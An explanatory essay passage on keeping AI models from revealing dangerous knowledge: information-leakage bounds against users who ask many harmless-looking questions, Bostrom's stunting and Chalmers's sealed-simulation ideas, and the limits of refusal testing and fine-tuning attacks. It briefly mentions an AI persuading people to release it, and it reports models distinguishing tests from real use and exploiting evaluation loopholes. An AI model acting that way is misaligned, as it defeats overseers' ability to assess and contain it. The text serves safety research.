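A company that keeps its model's weights private can also limit what the model's answers reveal. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) works out what a guarantee of such a limit would look like. It considers a user who wants the answer to a dangerous question and asks a series of harmless-looking ones instead.

They first need a measure of how much the user has gained. Mutual information would count any change in the user's beliefs, but a company doesn't mind if the user becomes confident of a wrong or harmless answer. So they count only movement towards the dangerous answers. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the user gave to answer $a$ beforehand, $p(a \mid h)$ is the probability after the conversation $h$, and $A$ is the set of dangerous answers, the leakage is

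$$\sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid h) \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(a)}$$

Multiplying by the final probability makes the measure reflect how useful the answer has become. A user whose confidence rises from 10 to 90 per cent gains about 2.9 bits, while one whose confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent gains only 0.03 bits, although both have become nine times as confident.

A safe system keeps the expected leakage below a limit for every user and every set of questions. Checking every set is infeasible, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound on the total leakage based on the leakage from each answer. If each answer leaks at most $\epsilon$, then $k$ answers leak at most $k\epsilon$ plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. This term is zero if, once the secret is known, one answer gives no further information about another. In the two-coin example, this term accounts for the entire bit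 leaked.

They also describe a mechanism that meets the limit. For each question, the system gives its real answer with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\text{largest leak from any single answer}},\ 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns an empty reply. Suppose the company wants 100 answers to leak no more than 0.1 bits in total, and the most revealing answer would leak one bit. Each answer may then leak 0.001 bits on average, so the system answers one question in a thousand.

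Honest users get empty replies at the same rate, and those replies are useless to them too. The company could apply the mechanism only to risky subjects, but the user in this scenario succeeds by asking questions that don't look risky. The guarantee also makes a complete leak rare, not impossible. When the system does answer the most revealing question, the user gets the whole bit.

A better mechanism might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism makes the system less useful to some degree. An honest user can learn a lot only if their question has little to do with the dangerous one, or if the answers also lead malicious users towards harmless conclusions. A doctor who needs to know how a pathogen spreads would therefore be among the users such a system helps least.

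The mathematics also depends on things that a company doesn't know. It has to account for every set of beliefs a malicious user might start with and for how many questions that user will ask. Someone with ten accounts can ask ten times as many questions, and two people can share what they learn. Dinur and Nissim found similar problems in databases, where accurate answers to enough questions reveal almost everything.

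### Sealing a system off

Some philosophers have considered the more drastic approach of cutting a system off from nearly all information about the world. In a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discusses limiting what an AI can do or know, which he calls stunting. John Danaher, summarizing the chapter for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, writes that an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome its handicaps.

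One form of stunting restricts the AI to a narrow subject, such as the chemistry of peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins). According to the IEET summary, Bostrom doubted that the data would be as narrow as it looked. Peptide data might imply facts about other subjects or turn out to matter in unexpected fields, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might work out a great deal by pure reasoning. For example, peptide measurements reflect the laws of physics, and a scientific dataset reflects what its authors thought worth measuring.

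The dilemma assumes that intelligence and knowledge increase and decrease together, which the filtering experiments partly contradict. O'Brien and colleagues' models lost much of their hazardous biology knowledge but almost none of their general ability. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the chapter, asks whether having many separate capabilities would make an AI easier or harder to stunt by the right amount. It seems to make this easier for the models that researchers have filtered so far. But Bostrom's argument concerns a far more capable reasoner, and these experiments can't show what such a system would infer.

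In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered building an advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, so that people could study it before deciding whether to let it interact with our world. He concluded that perfect isolation is impossible, or at least pointless, because the AI is useful only if people observe it, and observing it lets out information that can influence them.

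Chalmers added that information must not leak in either, since an AI that understood people could persuade them to release it. This restriction on knowledge is hard to enforce because the designers choose the simulated world's laws, and their choices may contain quirks that reveal something about them. For instance, an AI might notice that its physics looks convenient for a computer to calculate and suspect that it is running on one.

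He also suggested hiding part of the AI's own situation from it. The simulated world would have simple physics, and the AI's mind would run outside that physics. If the AI examined its own body, it would find nothing that did the thinking, and would probably conclude that minds are separate from matter. It would be wrong about its brain but right that its mind lay outside the physics it could study. SilentCal's question-answering AI would similarly have a nearly accurate account that is wrong about one thing.

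Isolation can guarantee that an AI doesn't know a particular secret. If designers fix every detail of a simulated world before generating a password, the AI inside can't learn the password until somebody communicates with it. Isolation can't guarantee that the AI knows nothing about people in general, because people built the world and the AI could learn about them from it.

AlphaZero, which learned chess from its rules alone, is about as close to a sealed system as any famous AI program. It had almost no information about people, but it was useful only for playing board games. Language models are at the other extreme because people wrote most of the text they learn from.

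Getting useful work from an isolated AI system usually requires sending information back to it. Suppose an AI that knows nothing about people designs transit networks, and a city tells it only whether each design is acceptable. Each reply carries at most one bit, but a thousand replies can carry a thousand bits about what people want. The city could keep the AI ignorant by using the first design without replying, but it would then be less likely to get a good one.

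*Superintelligence 13* also points out that methods like these may only buy time, because someone less careful can build an AI without them. Chalmers likewise thought isolation was hopeless against an extremely intelligent system but still worth using in the early stages.

### What testing can add

A developer without a proof can still test the model. Suppose testers ask it for restricted knowledge 300 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate were $p$ and the trials were independent, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

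$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing that a rate is below one in a million would take about three million failures in a row.

A one per cent success rate may not be low enough. A user who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, although they may not recognise the right answer. A million people who each try once would get about 10,000 right answers.

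The calculation also applies only to the kind of trial that the testers ran. If they asked 30 questions in ten wordings each, the model's answers to different wordings of the same question are probably correlated, so the 300 trials provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would. If they asked in English without a search tool, the result doesn't show how the model would answer in French or with search. An attacker looks for a prompt that works instead of picking at random from the testers' list. All 300 trials can fail even if a prompt that the testers never tried would succeed every time.

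The model may also behave differently in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This precaution is sensible because a test can find a danger but can't prove its absence.

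Noninterference suggests a test in which the developer changes the secret instead of the question. The developer could invent a thousand facts, choose each one's value at random from ten equally likely options, and add documents that mention these facts to the unfiltered training data. After filtering and training, a model that had learned nothing about them should rank the chosen value first about 10 per cent of the time. A higher rate would reveal a leak even if the model never stated a fact outright. The test would measure how well the filter works, but not whether the model is ignorant of real virology, because invented facts lack the connections that make real ones easy to infer.

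Fine-tuning is a stronger test than asking questions because it doesn't depend on testers finding the right prompt or on the model's cooperation. Each step adjusts the weights directly towards producing the restricted answers, so a model that has only learned to refuse usually starts giving them quickly. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little further fine-tuning, or manipulating the model's activations, recovered information that the model had supposedly forgotten.

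When fine-tuning succeeds, testers still have to work out whether it uncovered old knowledge or taught something new, as Deeb and Roger did. When it fails, the result covers only the texts, learning rate and number of steps used in that attack. A model that resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may fail after 20,000, or after 1,000 with better text. The 300-trial calculation can't extend the result to other attacks, because nobody has a random sample of all the attacks people might invent.
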